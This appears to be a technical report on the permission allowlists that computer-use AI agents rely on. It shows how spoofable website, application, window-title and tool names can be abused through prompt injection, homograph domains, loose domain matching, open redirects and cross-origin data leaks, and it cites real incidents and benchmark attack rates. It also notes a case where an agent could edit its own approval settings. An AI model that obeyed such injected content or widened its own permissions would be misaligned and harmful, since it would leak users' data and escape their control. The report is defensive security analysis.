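# Spoofable identifiers as the basis for AI agent permission policies

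## What agent permission rules check, and who controls the names they use

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and often through commands and other tools as well. Anthropic offers one under the name Claude, OpenAI builds one into its Codex app, and Microsoft sells one to businesses in Copilot Studio. Whoever uses such an agent must set a permission policy, which determines which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which the software should block.

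Most permission policies rely on names. A typical rule lets the agent act on a certain website, in a certain application, in a window with a certain title, or through a certain tool. The name or mark that software uses to recognise one of these is an identifier, and an allowlist is a list of identifiers for which the policy permits an action. Browsers and company networks have relied on allowlists for decades. Agents create a new problem for these lists because they spend much of their time on material written by strangers, some of whom can also choose, copy or borrow the names on the list.

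### Between the proposed action and the click

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop on a user's behalf. For a computer-use agent, a program on the user's machine starts each turn of the loop by sending the model a screenshot. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shrinks the screenshot first. On a 16-inch MacBook Pro, it reduces the image from 3456 by 2234 pixels to roughly 1372 by 887, according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* (as of October 2026). The model returns a proposed action, such as clicking a given point or typing some text. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and starts again.

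The permission check belongs between the model's proposal of an action and its execution, when ordinary code can still refuse the request. A click specifies only a pair of coordinates and a keystroke only a letter, so the checking code has to work out which application is under the pointer, or which window will receive the typing, and then look that application up in the policy. According to Jha's reconstruction in *A Finder Authorization Bypass in Claude Code Computer Use on macOS*, Claude Code found the application under the pointer and compared its bundle identifier, a text label that every Mac application carries, with the user's approvals for the session. Finder, the Mac's file manager, escaped this comparison until Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.243, in August 2026.

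Christodorescu and colleagues identify this translation from coordinates to names as one of the hard problems. Rules about clicks and keystrokes are brittle, since the same click can open a menu on one screen and send money on another. Much higher-level rules, such as "only do what the task needs", may be too vague for code to enforce. Phone operating systems avoid the problem by making every app request access to the camera or contacts at one fixed boundary, where the system checks permissions. Agents often have no such boundary, which makes it difficult to achieve complete mediation, meaning that every action passes through the check.

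It also matters whether ordinary code or a trained model does the checking. Ordinary code gives the same answer every time, while a trained model or classifier gives the right answer with some probability. If it stops 99% of forbidden actions, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Current products combine the two methods. Claude Code, for example, uses ordinary code for its list of approved applications and a model's judgment to scan for suspicious on-screen instructions.

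Screen control is also only one of the ways an agent can act. Claude Code tries a dedicated connector first, then a shell command, then its browser extension, and controls the screen last. Each route has its own identifiers (tools, commands, websites and applications, respectively), so an allowlist of applications doesn't restrict the agent when it uses a connector.

### What current products ask for

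Computer use in Claude Code is off by default, and turning it on does not grant access to any application. When a task first needs an application, a prompt lists the applications Claude would control, any extras such as clipboard access, and how many other applications the software will hide while Claude works. For terminals and code editors, the prompt includes a warning that approval is equivalent to shell access, the ability to run commands. For Finder, the warning is that the application can read or write any file. With or without a warning, the user chooses "Allow for this session" or "Deny".

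What Claude can do in an approved application also depends on the tier Anthropic assigns to it. Claude can see browsers and trading platforms but not operate them, can click and scroll in terminals and code editors but not type, and has full control of everything else. Users cannot change the tiers, according to Anthropic's desktop documentation from September 2026. The November version keeps them fixed and adds background use on macOS. The tiers push browser work towards the browser extension, which has its own site permissions. But because full control is the default, Claude would presumably have full control of a browser that Anthropic's sorting failed to recognise.

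Denying access to an application has limits too. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (November 2026 version) gives the example of a link in an approved email program, which can open Chrome when clicked even if the user never approved Chrome. The software can hide the Chrome window from Claude but cannot stop the link from opening. The same page lists investment and cryptocurrency applications as blocked by default, while the Claude Code documentation lists trading platforms as view-only, so anyone relying on these defaults should check them for the specific product.

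OpenAI's Codex also asks before it uses an application, but the user's approval can last longer. If the user chooses "Always allow", Codex can use the application in future tasks without asking, until the user removes it from a list in the settings. Codex cannot automate terminals or itself, because that could get around its own security policies, and it cannot approve the operating system's security prompts. These rules come from the May 2026 version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* page, and the June version had the same approval wording. Both versions cover only macOS, though a blog post of 4 June, *Codex Computer Use on Windows* (2026), describes the feature on Windows. Codex has a separate list for websites and, according to OpenAI's *Codex app settings*, asks before using a site unless the user has allowlisted it.

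Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, has three permission modes, which Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* set out in August 2026 under new names:

- "Manually approve" (formerly "Ask before acting") has Claude propose a plan that names the websites it will use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude works within it and asks before going to any other site.
- "Automatically approve" replaces most of the questions with an automated safety review of each action.
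- "Skip all approvals" (formerly "Act without asking") removes both the questions and the review.

A user can also choose "Always allow actions on this site", but Claude still asks before it downloads a file, enters potentially sensitive information or grants an authorization, and the guide prohibits purchases. These rules depend on what the action does and apply regardless of the site's name. Organisations can add their own allowlists and blocklists, and Anthropic recommended in August 2026 that they begin with a restrictive allowlist.

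An April 2026 Microsoft preview document for Copilot Studio explains plainly what the software compares. By default, the agent can operate any website or application. Administrators can restrict it by entering domains, with optional wildcards for subdomains, and applications by product name or process name, such as "Microsoft Edge" or "msedge". The restriction limits what the agent can interact with, but not what it can open. An agent limited to microsoft.com and Edge can still open Bing through Edge's search bar, but any attempt to interact with Bing fails. Administrators enter the same kinds of names to specify where the agent may use a stored password, where a false match would do more harm than a stray click.

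### The outsider and the confused deputy

The adversary is an outsider who has no authority over the machine or the policy but can show the agent content, such as an email, a web page, a comment or a document. A dishonest employee, or a model that pursues its own aims, would require different defences.

An outsider's main method is prompt injection, which means putting text or images in material an agent reads so that the agent treats them as instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may follow that instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending commands and data separately so that the database could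 never run data as a command. David C doubts that this fix will work for language models, because a model receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next without internally separating instructions from data.

Agents sometimes have to act on what they read, so forbidding this outright would not work either. An agent summarising a bug report may need to follow a reference to a second report, and it learns how to use a tool from documentation that somebody else wrote. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a useful change of plan from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it departs from the task.

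David C suggests thinking of the model as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). At Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, users could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

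Every check in the story worked as designed. The compiler held authority from both the user and the operators, and could not show which one it was using for a given file. Hardy recalls that each patch either opened a hole or broke a legitimate program, and that the condition for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s. He thought the trouble arose because a file's name was separate from the authority to write to it. His remedy was a capability, a single token that both identifies the file and grants access to it, so that knowing the name alone gives a user no access.

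An agent with a name-based policy is in much the same position as the compiler. It holds the user's logins and approvals, and it gets the names of sites, files and tools partly from text that outsiders supply. A compiler's designers can fix the confusion, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises limiting what they can do with safeguards that do not depend on the model. An allowlist in ordinary code is one such safeguard. It helps only if the person who fooled the model cannot also pass the list's check.

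### Four grades of identifier

How hard that is depends on what it takes to produce a false name. Identifiers fall into four grades on this measure.

A shown identifier is something displayed on the screen, such as a window title, a logo or a picture of a padlock. Anyone who controls part of the screen can draw one. A self-declared identifier is information that a program or tool provides about itself to other software, such as a process name or a label marking the tool as read-only. The developer chooses this information, and generally nobody has verified it.

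A registered identifier, such as a domain name, comes from a registry that gives each name to only one holder. The registry does not vouch for the holder, and a stranger can register a similar name cheaply. A signed identifier is bound to a cryptographic key. An application's code signature, for instance, shows who published the program and whether anyone has altered it since. To forge a signed identifier, an attacker has to steal the key or deceive whoever certifies it. Websites combine these top two grades. A browser separates sites by origin (the scheme, host and port of the address). For an HTTPS site, it also verifies a certificate that ties the registered host name to a key.

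A rule should be graded by the identifier it checks. Microsoft signs Edge, but an allowlist entry that checks only for "msedge" relies on a self-declared process name, so Edge's signature does not make the rule any stronger.

Low-grade identifiers, such as the labels a tool's author gives it, are still useful if they can only make a policy stricter. OpenAI says Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool labeled destructive, even if the tool is also labeled read-only. A dishonest author can make this rule useless by omitting the destructive label, but adding it never lets a tool avoid approval. A rule that waived approval for every tool labeled read-only would let the author decide whether approval is needed.

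Besides the grade, four questions apply to any rule: who writes the name, who can change it, who checks it, and when. The second question applies to the allowlist itself as well as the names on it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe how Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, could edit its own settings file, so an injected instruction could add commands to the list that ran without approval. They recommend putting such files beyond the agent's reach. Claude in Chrome is less strict and requires explicit permission, in every mode, before Claude modifies permission settings.

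### Four ways for a rule to fail

Whether a lookalike name works depends on who or what checks it. A homograph, a name that looks like another but uses different characters, can fool a person reading an approval prompt, but an exact comparison in code will reject it. An exact comparison of process names can still match the wrong program, because two programs can have the same process name.

A permission rule can list a trustworthy name but match it too loosely. NIST's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database published in February 2026, records a case in Claude Code before version 1.0.111. When the agent fetched web pages, it recognised trusted domains such as docs.python.org by checking only how the address began. An outsider could have registered a longer domain that started with the same characters and passed the check. Wildcards can cause a milder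 version of the problem, because an entry covering all of a company's subdomains also covers any that the company has let someone else use.

A rule can also fail when the name is right and the comparison is exact, if someone else's content sits under that name. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent. A user asked it to look into an issue on GitHub, a site where outsiders can post text. Hostile text in the issue led the agent to take personal data from a site where the user was logged in and send it to a page the attacker controlled. The site hosting the issue really was GitHub, and a signature would have confirmed that. An allowlist that included GitHub but not the attacker's page might have stopped the agent from sending the data, but it would still have let the agent read the hostile text.

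The remaining failure is that a target can change after approval, during the check-to-use gap between checking it and acting on it. This gap may last a fraction of a second, if a new window appears just before the click lands, or it may last months. Claude Code's approvals end with the session, or after 30 minutes in sessions that its Dispatch feature starts on the user's behalf, whereas a Codex user who chose "Always allow" in spring may still be relying on that answer in autumn, several updates later. Shorter approvals narrow the gap but require more prompts, and people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them.

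### An expense-claims assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an agent for expense claims. The agent reads receipts and suppliers' emails, fills in a form on the company's claims portal, compares totals in a desktop accounting program called LedgerDesk, and submits the claim. It also uses a receipt-lookup tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call outside tools. Each MCP tool comes with a tool description, text that tells the model what the tool does and when to use it. The company's policy has four rules:

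1. The agent may click and type on any page whose address begins with claims.example.com.
2. It may operate any program whose process name is LedgerDesk.
3. It may press "Submit" without asking if the title of the front window contains "Expense claim".
4. It may call the tool named receipt_lookup without asking, because the tool's description states that it only reads data.

| Rule | Who writes the name | Who can change it, or what lies behind it | Who checks, and when | Grade |
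|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website | The company, through a domain registrar | The company, plus anyone whose text the portal displays | The agent's software, at each page load | Registered |
| Application | LedgerDesk's developer | Anyone who can install or rename a program on the machine | The agent's software, when the program starts | Self-declared |
| Window title | The author of the program or web page in the window | The same author, at any moment | The model, from the latest screenshot | Shown |
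| Tool | Whoever runs the tool's server | The same operator, at any update | The agent's software, once, when an employee connects the tool | Self-declared |

The website rule has the best identifier of the four but loses some of that advantage because it repeats the comparison that Anthropic had to correct in Claude Code. It would also do nothing about a supplier's note that the genuine portal displays next to a claim. The application rule has a lower grade but may be safer in practice, because an outsider who wants to abuse it must first get a program onto the employee's machine, which is much harder than sending an email.

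The tool rule relies on a description that the tool's operator wrote and can change. The software checked this description only once, when the employee connected the tool, and a later version could keep the same name but write data.

The window-title rule, which lets the agent submit claims for payment, is the worst of the four. Browsers usually show a web page's title in the window's title bar, so any supplier with a website can make it read "Expense claim". The model checks the title from a screenshot, and this is the same model the outsider is trying to fool.

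## Rules that name a website

The expense assistant's website rule lets it act on any page whose address begins with claims.example.com. An address can begin this way and still belong to someone else, because the part that identifies the owner is further to the right, and the owner can write almost anything in front of it.

### How to read a web address

The claims portal's full address starts with a scheme, HTTPS, which makes the browser encrypt the connection and verify the site's certificate. The host name, claims.example.com, comes next, sometimes followed by a port number, which selects one service on that host. If the address gives no port, the browser uses 443 for HTTPS. The rest is a path, which locates a page within the site, and sometimes parameters, which pass the site extra information such as a claim number.

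Dots divide a host name into labels, and *ClaimMirage* (Chiba, Nakano and Koide, 2026) explains who controls which ones. In claims.example.com, the last label, com, is the top-level domain, and example.com is the registrable domain, the part that somebody registers. (Under some endings, such as co.uk, the registrable domain has three labels.) The registrant can normally create any subdomain to the left of it or delegate one to somebody else. A stranger who owned example.net could therefore set up claims.example.com.example.net without asking anyone, or put "claims.example.com" in the path or parameters. Only the registrable domain has to come from a registry, and its holder can choose the rest of the address.

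Browsers separate sites by origin. Two pages share an origin only if their scheme, host name and port all match, so an origin is narrower than a registrable domain. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page that www.example.com serves over unencrypted HTTP. Another page in the same folder has the same origin, but the HTTPS version of the page has a different one, as do the versions at port 8080 and at example.com without the "www". A domain can therefore contain many origins, possibly run by different departments or suppliers, and an allowlist entry for the domain and its subdomains covers all of them.

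The table compares three ways of writing the expense assistant's rule. It assumes that the "begins with" comparison ignores the scheme.

| Page the agent is on | Begins with claims.example.com | Any subdomain of example.com | Exactly HTTPS, claims.example.com, port 443 |
|---|---|---|---|
| claims.example.com over HTTPS | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| claims.example.com over unencrypted HTTP | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
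| claims.example.com over HTTPS, port 8443 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| survey.example.com, run by an outside supplier | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| claims.example.com.example.net, set up by a stranger | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| claims.exаmple.com, with a Cyrillic "а" in "example" | Refused | Refused | Refused |

All three comparisons reject the host name with the Cyrillic letter, although a person would be least likely to notice that one.

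### Lookalike letters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, lists the Latin "a" as U+0061 and the Cyrillic "а" as U+0430. Most fonts draw the two letters identically, so someone reading the address bar would see no difference between example.com and a copy containing the Cyrillic letter. Software compares the numbers, and an exact comparison finds a mismatch at the third character.

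Domain names originally allowed only the letters A to Z, digits and a few other characters, which left little room for lookalike names. Around 2000, standards bodies were preparing to allow other alphabets. Gabrilovich and Gontmakher warned in *The Homograph Attack* (2002) that this would let people forge familiar names, and demonstrated it by legally registering a version of microsoft.com that contained Russian letters. They also recalled a hoax from April 2000, in which a fake Bloomberg news page drove up the share price of PairGain Technologies by 31% before the price collapsed. Many readers believed the page even though it had a numerical address instead of a domain name.

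The new names, called internationalised domain names, still had to work with the Domain Name System (DNS), the directory browsers use to find a site's server. DNS handled only the old characters, so browsers convert each part of a name that contains new ones into Punycode, an encoding that uses only the old characters, and add the prefix "xn--". *Internationalized Domain Names (IDN) in Google Chrome*, Chromium's documentation of Chrome's display rules, gives the example of öbb.at, which becomes xn--bb-eka.at. A forged name and the real one always differ in Punycode, so a browser can expose a suspicious name by displaying it in that form.

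Browser makers took years to decide when to display international domain names. In February 2005, a post to the Full Disclosure mailing list reported that browsers were displaying forged names as if they were real. Opera replied that its implementation was correct and would not change, while Mozilla offered a setting that turned international names off. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, Firefox at first displayed international names only under a list of top-level domains whose registries had satisfactory rules against spoofing. In 2012 it added a test of the characters in a name. If a label mixes Latin letters with Cyrillic or Greek ones, Firefox displays it in Punycode, unless the top-level domain is on the earlier list.

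This test misses a name written entirely in Cyrillic. Cyrillic has lookalikes for every letter of "apple", and in 2017 the researcher Xudong Zheng registered a domain spelled with them. CIO reported that it looked virtually identical to apple.com in Chrome, Firefox and Opera on Windows and Linux. Google added a check to Chrome 58 so that it displays such names in Punycode. According to its page, Mozilla leaves them to the registries, partly because it doesn't want to treat other alphabets as second-class.

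Chrome now also compares names by their "skeleton", the form left after removing accents and replacing each character with a standard lookalike. If a name has the same skeleton as one of the 500 most popular domains, or as a site the user has recently engaged with, Chrome displays a full-page warning. A company's claims portal is unlikely to be among those 500, so the check would protect it only if the user had recently engaged with it. An agent that starts with a fresh browser profile presumably has no such history. In 2020, University of Illinois researchers told Mozilla in a bug report that Chrome still displayed some forged names normally, including imitations of .gov and .mil sites.

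Much of the underlying method comes from Unicode Technical Standard 39, the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025). The standard recommends which characters to allow in identifiers and defines tests for confusable names, because machines can easily tell any two character sequences apart but people often cannot. In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, paultendo counts about 6,565 characters mapped in the standard's list of lookalikes and stresses that the list is for detecting lookalikes, not for normalising names.

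An allowlist check should compare the Punycode forms of addresses exactly and use skeletons only to produce warnings. If a programmer worried about homographs had the check convert every address to its skeleton before comparing it with the list, a forged name would match the trusted one and pass.

The best time to warn is when somebody adds an entry to the allowlist. If an administrator copies in a forged address from an email, an exact comparison will let the agent use the wrong site every time. Showing the Punycode form of each new entry would expose the mistake before it took effect.

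### Whether models notice a disguised address

Some agents have the model read the address and decide whether the site looks genuine. If the model sees the address only in a screenshot, the Latin and Cyrillic letters have the same shape, and shrinking the screenshot removes any small differences between them. If it receives the address as text, the two letters are different input, so it could in principle notice the difference.

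Few published tests show whether models notice lookalike characters in domain names, and the larger studies used other disguises. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) searched its collection for unusual characters and found them in only five emails, where they were artefacts of old email software. The models classified those emails correctly in 42 of 45 predictions, but this small sample could not test a deliberate swap, such as a Cyrillic "о" for a Latin "o" in a domain name.

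In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) disguised the addresses of known malicious websites by changing only the subdomain, path or parameters. They gave the addresses to 12 models, in scenarios such as parcel tracking and food delivery, and warned the models about possible attacks. The models accepted the address in 32.9% to 99.9% of attempts, depending on the model. Addresses that contained a well-known domain name worked 60.9% of the time on average, and those that contained a reassuring phrase about the service worked 71.5% of the time.

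Those figures probably overstate the risk for a current agent. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Llama 2, the prompts presented the links as official or trusted, and Kong and colleagues rewrote the least effective disguises. They then trained a small model, Llama 2 7B, on 280 labelled addresses to act as a filter. Training reduced the attack success rate against that model by 81 percentage points on average, but 70% of the disguised addresses in the weather scenario still got through.

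In September 2026, Chiba and colleagues had five open-weight models decide whether misspelled versions of 64 brands' names deserved a security alert. Some of the names contained a claim such as "not-phishing" or "official", while others contained a neutral term of the same length, such as "not-archived", as a control. For Llama 3.3 70B, claims of harmlessness in the registrable domain reduced alerts by 45.3 percentage points in one setting, even though the prompt supplied the brand's real domain. When the prompt didn't include the real domain, words like "official" increased the same model's alerts by 65.6 points.

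The effect of claims of harmlessness depended heavily on the model. When Gemma 3 27B had the real domain to compare with, they reduced its alerts by at most 1.4 points. With the real domain in the prompt, showing the parts of the name separately removed the effect on Llama of claims in the subdomain, but made the smallest Gemma model much easier to fool. With neither the brand nor its domain in the prompt, showing the parts separately made Llama much easier to fool too. A policy writer could hardly predict which combination would be safe. Adding a claim such as "not-phishing" doesn't help a fake name get past ordinary code that compares it with an allowlist, because the code only checks whether the characters match.

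Models also mistake real domains for imitations. *Training Large Language Models for Advanced Typosquatting Detection* (2025) reports 98% accuracy for a model trained to recognise imitation domains, but the model flagged duke-energy.com, Duke Energy's real address. The spelling of a domain cannot establish who owns it. Somebody has to look that up, and an allowlist records the result so that the agent does not have to guess. A model's warning is still useful as an extra reason to stop, particularly on sites that nobody has listed.

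### Two loose comparisons in shipped products

Code that checks a website's name is reliable only if it compares names correctly. The Claude Code flaw CVE-2026-24052, fixed in version 1.0.111, came from checking whether a domain began with a trusted name. NIST's entry gives the example of modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, which would have passed as a trusted domain even though it belongs to whoever owns example.com. Claude Code could then have sent requests, possibly carrying data, to an attacker's site without the user's consent.

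NIST published the entry on 3 February 2026 but had not given the flaw its own score. GitHub rated it 7.1 out of 10, or "high", on version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. The rating reflects a potentially serious loss of confidential data, but no direct effect on the system's integrity or availability. An attacker would have needed no account or special access.

Comparing from the right-hand end is better, but badexample.com also ends with example.com, so a rule for subdomains has to include the dot before the domain. Even then, the rule covers every subdomain the company has, and a flaw in Anthropic's Chrome extension showed how much that can include.

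Koi, a security company, found that flaw and named it ShadowPrompt. The extension accepted messages from any subdomain of claude.ai, and one kind of message, which Anthropic had intended for an introductory demonstration, passed text straight to Claude as if the user had written it. One of the subdomains hosted code from Arkose Labs, an outside supplier of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots. An old version of that code was still online, and a weakness in it let other websites run their own code on that subdomain.

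As a result, any page a user visited could give Claude instructions without a click or a permission prompt. Koi says the possible consequences include reading files in Google Drive, exporting chat histories and sending email as the user. The extension had more than three million users. Koi gives no severity score, but the consequences look worse than those of the Claude Code flaw, because a false match in the extension let a site give instructions as if it were the user, while one in Claude Code let the agent contact a site. The extension's flaw is part of the wider problem of forged instructions and approvals.

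The wildcard entry was accurate, since Anthropic owned the subdomain, but it was much too broad for the authority it granted. Koi reported the problem on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a fix that accepted messages only from the exact origin of claude.ai over HTTPS. Older copies of the extension remained exposed until Arkose Labs fixed its code on 19 February. Koi advises users to have version 1.0.41 or later.

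### The right site with the wrong content

An exact origin check would have stopped both attacks, but it cannot distinguish a site's owner from the people who post there. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested four web agents, including OpenAI's Operator, with hostile text of the kind that outsiders can place in comments, reviews and advertisements on legitimate sites. The text was disguised as helpful advice about the user's task. Nine kinds of attack, including leaking passwords and local files, succeeded 80% to 100% of the time. Newer models may resist better than these 2025 agents, but an attacker still only needs to be able to post on a site that the agent will visit.

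Private messages can also carry such text. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that used a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of the page or the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them out. Every page it read came from Instagram itself. Trail of Bits notes that the same kind of attack can affect any site that displays other people's content, including Slack, LinkedIn, GitHub and Wikipedia.

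A website can respond to a request by redirecting the browser to another address, and many do so for logins or to count clicks. Some will forward visitors to any address a link specifies, which is known as an open redirect. If the agent's software checks only the first address, a redirect can take the agent from a trusted site to an untrusted one. Chrome applies its lookalike warning to redirects as well as direct visits, and permission software should likewise check each address before the agent visits it.

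Checking only where the agent finally arrives would be too late to prevent a leak. The address in a request can contain data, which the receiving site gets before the agent clicks on anything. Copilot Studio's allowlist limits which sites the agent can interact with but not which it can open, so it presumably wouldn't prevent this kind of leak.

Even requests to allowed domains can leak data. Trail of Bits put stolen text into the names of Wikipedia subdomains that did not exist. Anyone watching unencrypted DNS traffic could read the text in the lookup, even without a response from Wikipedia. The firm also leaked data through Google searches by including unusual terms that a site owner can monitor. An allowlist of exact hosts would block the invented subdomains, but not the searches if the agent is allowed to use Google.

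### Agents that carry data between sites

Ordinary browsers contain this sort of damage with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading a page on another, even if both are open at once or one appears in a frame inside the other. An agent can get around this restriction without exploiting a flaw in the browser, because it can read one page and then type into another, as a person would.

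In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested whether AI agents in seven products could read content from other origins. They built test pages on separate domains and tried the same requests in each product in late January and early February 2026. ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity Comet all read the contents of frames from other origins. Brave Leo, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Atlas without Agent Mode did not. Only Edge freely read tabs from other origins. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

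To steal data this way, an attacker also needs a working prompt injection. Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the complete theft in Atlas, both from a frame to the page around it and in reverse. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had the necessary access but refused the simple injected instructions. The researchers had not tried to write sophisticated ones, so those refusals are weak evidence of safety. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

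Claude for Chrome worried the researchers most, because it could run its own code inside any page. They gave all the companies more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft responded thoughtfully, while OpenAI declined the report because it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic had not replied when the paper appeared. The paper recommends that users avoid agentic browsers for now. The project page by Roesner and Kohlbrenner, updated in April 2026, advises proceeding with caution.

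Wang and colleagues measured the problem in June 2026 with stronger attacks. In each run, an agent first handled private information on one site, such as a bank or an airline, and then visited a page on another site where an attacker had planted instructions. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, copied the private data into the attacker's page in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are rough, because the pages were synthetic and each pair of sites had only three runs. Without planted instructions, the researchers saw no leaks between separately visited pages. When one page appeared in a frame inside another, however, the agents always leaked the framed page's data in response to an innocent request to summarise everything and paste the result.

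Their remedy, SOPGuard, applies the origin check to the agent itself. It labels whatever the agent reads with its origin and keeps that label on anything the agent writes from it. If the agent then tries to enter that text on a site with a different origin, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In the researchers' tests, it reduced violations to zero, had no significant effect on task performance, and added 2% to 6% to the running time.

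Trail of Bits proposes a stricter version. An agent that has read nothing may contact any site, and one that has read content from a single origin may contact only that origin. Once it has read content from two or more origins, it may not make any requests, because nobody can tell which content influenced its decision.

The expense assistant's job is to enter amounts from suppliers' emails in the claims portal. If it reads the emails in a browser, every claim moves data from one origin to another. Under the Trail of Bits rule, it would have to stop before submitting anything. SOPGuard would require confirmation for every claim, and employees would soon approve without looking. A company could instead approve the route from its webmail to the claims portal in advance and require confirmation for any other. A supplier could still try to influence the amount on a claim, but could not use that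 route to send the employee's other data to a new destination.

### What a domain allowlist is good for

If an agent can visit any website, anyone who can put one up, or show the agent a link to one, may be able to give it instructions. An allowlist means the attacker has to get text onto a listed site. For the expense assistant, this reduces the potential attackers from everyone on the internet to roughly the company's suppliers and anyone else who can email its staff. The company knows who many of these people are, and can stop paying a supplier that attacks it.

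A program can also compare an origin with a short list in far less time than a model takes to read a screenshot, and the result is the same however persuasive the page is. Password managers have relied on this kind of check for years. According to Chromium, they won't automatically fill in a password unless the domain matches exactly, so they can protect someone who has been completely fooled by a lookalike domain. An HTTPS origin is also hard to forge, because an attacker would have to take over the domain, the server or the certificate process, which is much harder than writing a comment.

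An allowlist works well for an agent that does the same job on the same few sites every day, but not for a research assistant, because a useful list would include many sites where strangers can post. Google has tried a more flexible approach in Chrome called "Agent Origin Sets", which limits the agent to origins related to its current task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner could not determine how Chrome decides which origins are related, or how well that decision would resist hostile content. If a model decides based on what it has read, an attacker might be able to get a site added by planting text for the model to read.

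Rules that name a website also need upkeep. Websites send users to other hosts to log in or pay, and each new host name can interrupt a task until an administrator approves it. A wildcard prevents these interruptions, but it is safer to add the few exact origins that the task needs, and to allow a wildcard only if one organisation controls every subdomain and none of them hosts outside code or user uploads. An origin that is allowed to display a page also shouldn't automatically be allowed to instruct the agent, as ShadowPrompt showed.

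A list of approved websites does not limit what the agent does on those sites. The same origin may let it save a draft, submit a claim and change the bank account for reimbursements, so limiting the agent there requires rules about the action and its effect.

### The expense assistant's website rule

The company could replace its "begins with" rule with this one:

1. The agent may click and type only in a page or frame whose origin, as reported by the browser, is exactly HTTPS, claims.example.com, port 443. The agent's software checks this immediately before each click or keystroke. The software also checks every address before opening it, including each step of a redirect, and opens only this origin and the exact origin of the company's webmail.

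The browser has to supply the origin, because the model might misread an address or rely on the page's own description of itself. The rule mentions frames because a click on the portal could land in a frame from another origin, which a check of the address bar would miss. Checking before every action, instead of once when the page loads, leaves less time for the page to change between the check and the action. If the software cannot tell which frame is under the pointer, it should refuse the click.

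This rule blocks the stranger's longer address, the Cyrillic forgery, the unencrypted version of the site and the supplier's survey page. It also causes an occasional interruption when the company moves the portal or adds a new login page. The agent can read suppliers' emails in the webmail but cannot click or type there, so the company has to either arrange for receipts to open without a click or write a separate rule that lets the agent open messages but not send them.

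The rule still wouldn't block a hostile note from a supplier, because the real portal displays it at the right origin next to the real claim. The company could have the portal show suppliers' notes in a frame from a separate origin. The rule would then keep the agent from clicking any link or button in a note, though the agent could still read the text and be misled by it.

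## Rules that name an application

The expense assistant's application rule lets it operate any program whose process name is LedgerDesk. That name is self-declared, but an application has several other names, some of which the operating system verifies, so a policy writer can often choose a more reliable one.

### The names one application carries

People recognise an application by its display name and icon, which the developer chooses and anyone else can copy. Apple's *Bundle configuration* lists the name users see and the identifier software uses as separate settings. Windows also separates the two. According to Microsoft's *Display Name is for Humans*, package identity exists to give software a stable and unambiguous way to recognise a package.

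Software identifies an application by its bundle identifier on a Mac and by its application ID, or package name, on Android. Both look like a web address written backwards, such as com.example.ledgerdesk, but a developer can generally use a domain in an identifier without owning it.

A process name usually comes from the program's filename, and a file path gives the file's location on disk. Anyone who can write to that location can put a different program there. Microsoft warns that path rules give weaker guarantees than rules about who signed the file, because path rules depend on access permissions that can change.

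The code signature is much harder to copy. Apple's 2016 guide *Understanding the Code Signature* explains how it works. The developer's software computes a hash, a short string of digits, from each part of the program and signs the hashes with a private key that only the developer should have. To verify the signature, the operating system computes the hashes again and compares them with the signed ones. If they match, nobody has altered the program since the holder of the key signed it.

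The signature comes with a certificate that names the key's owner. If a certificate authority such as Apple issued the certificate, the authority vouches for the publisher's identity. Developers can also issue certificates to themselves. In that case, the system can verify that two releases came from the same signer, but not who the signer is.

### What macOS, Windows and Android verify

The developer of a Mac app sets its bundle identifier in Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Apple's *bundle ID* help page says the identifier uniquely identifies an app throughout the system. But it also says that macOS opens a file with the first app it finds that has the right identifier, which suggests that two apps on the same Mac can have the same one.

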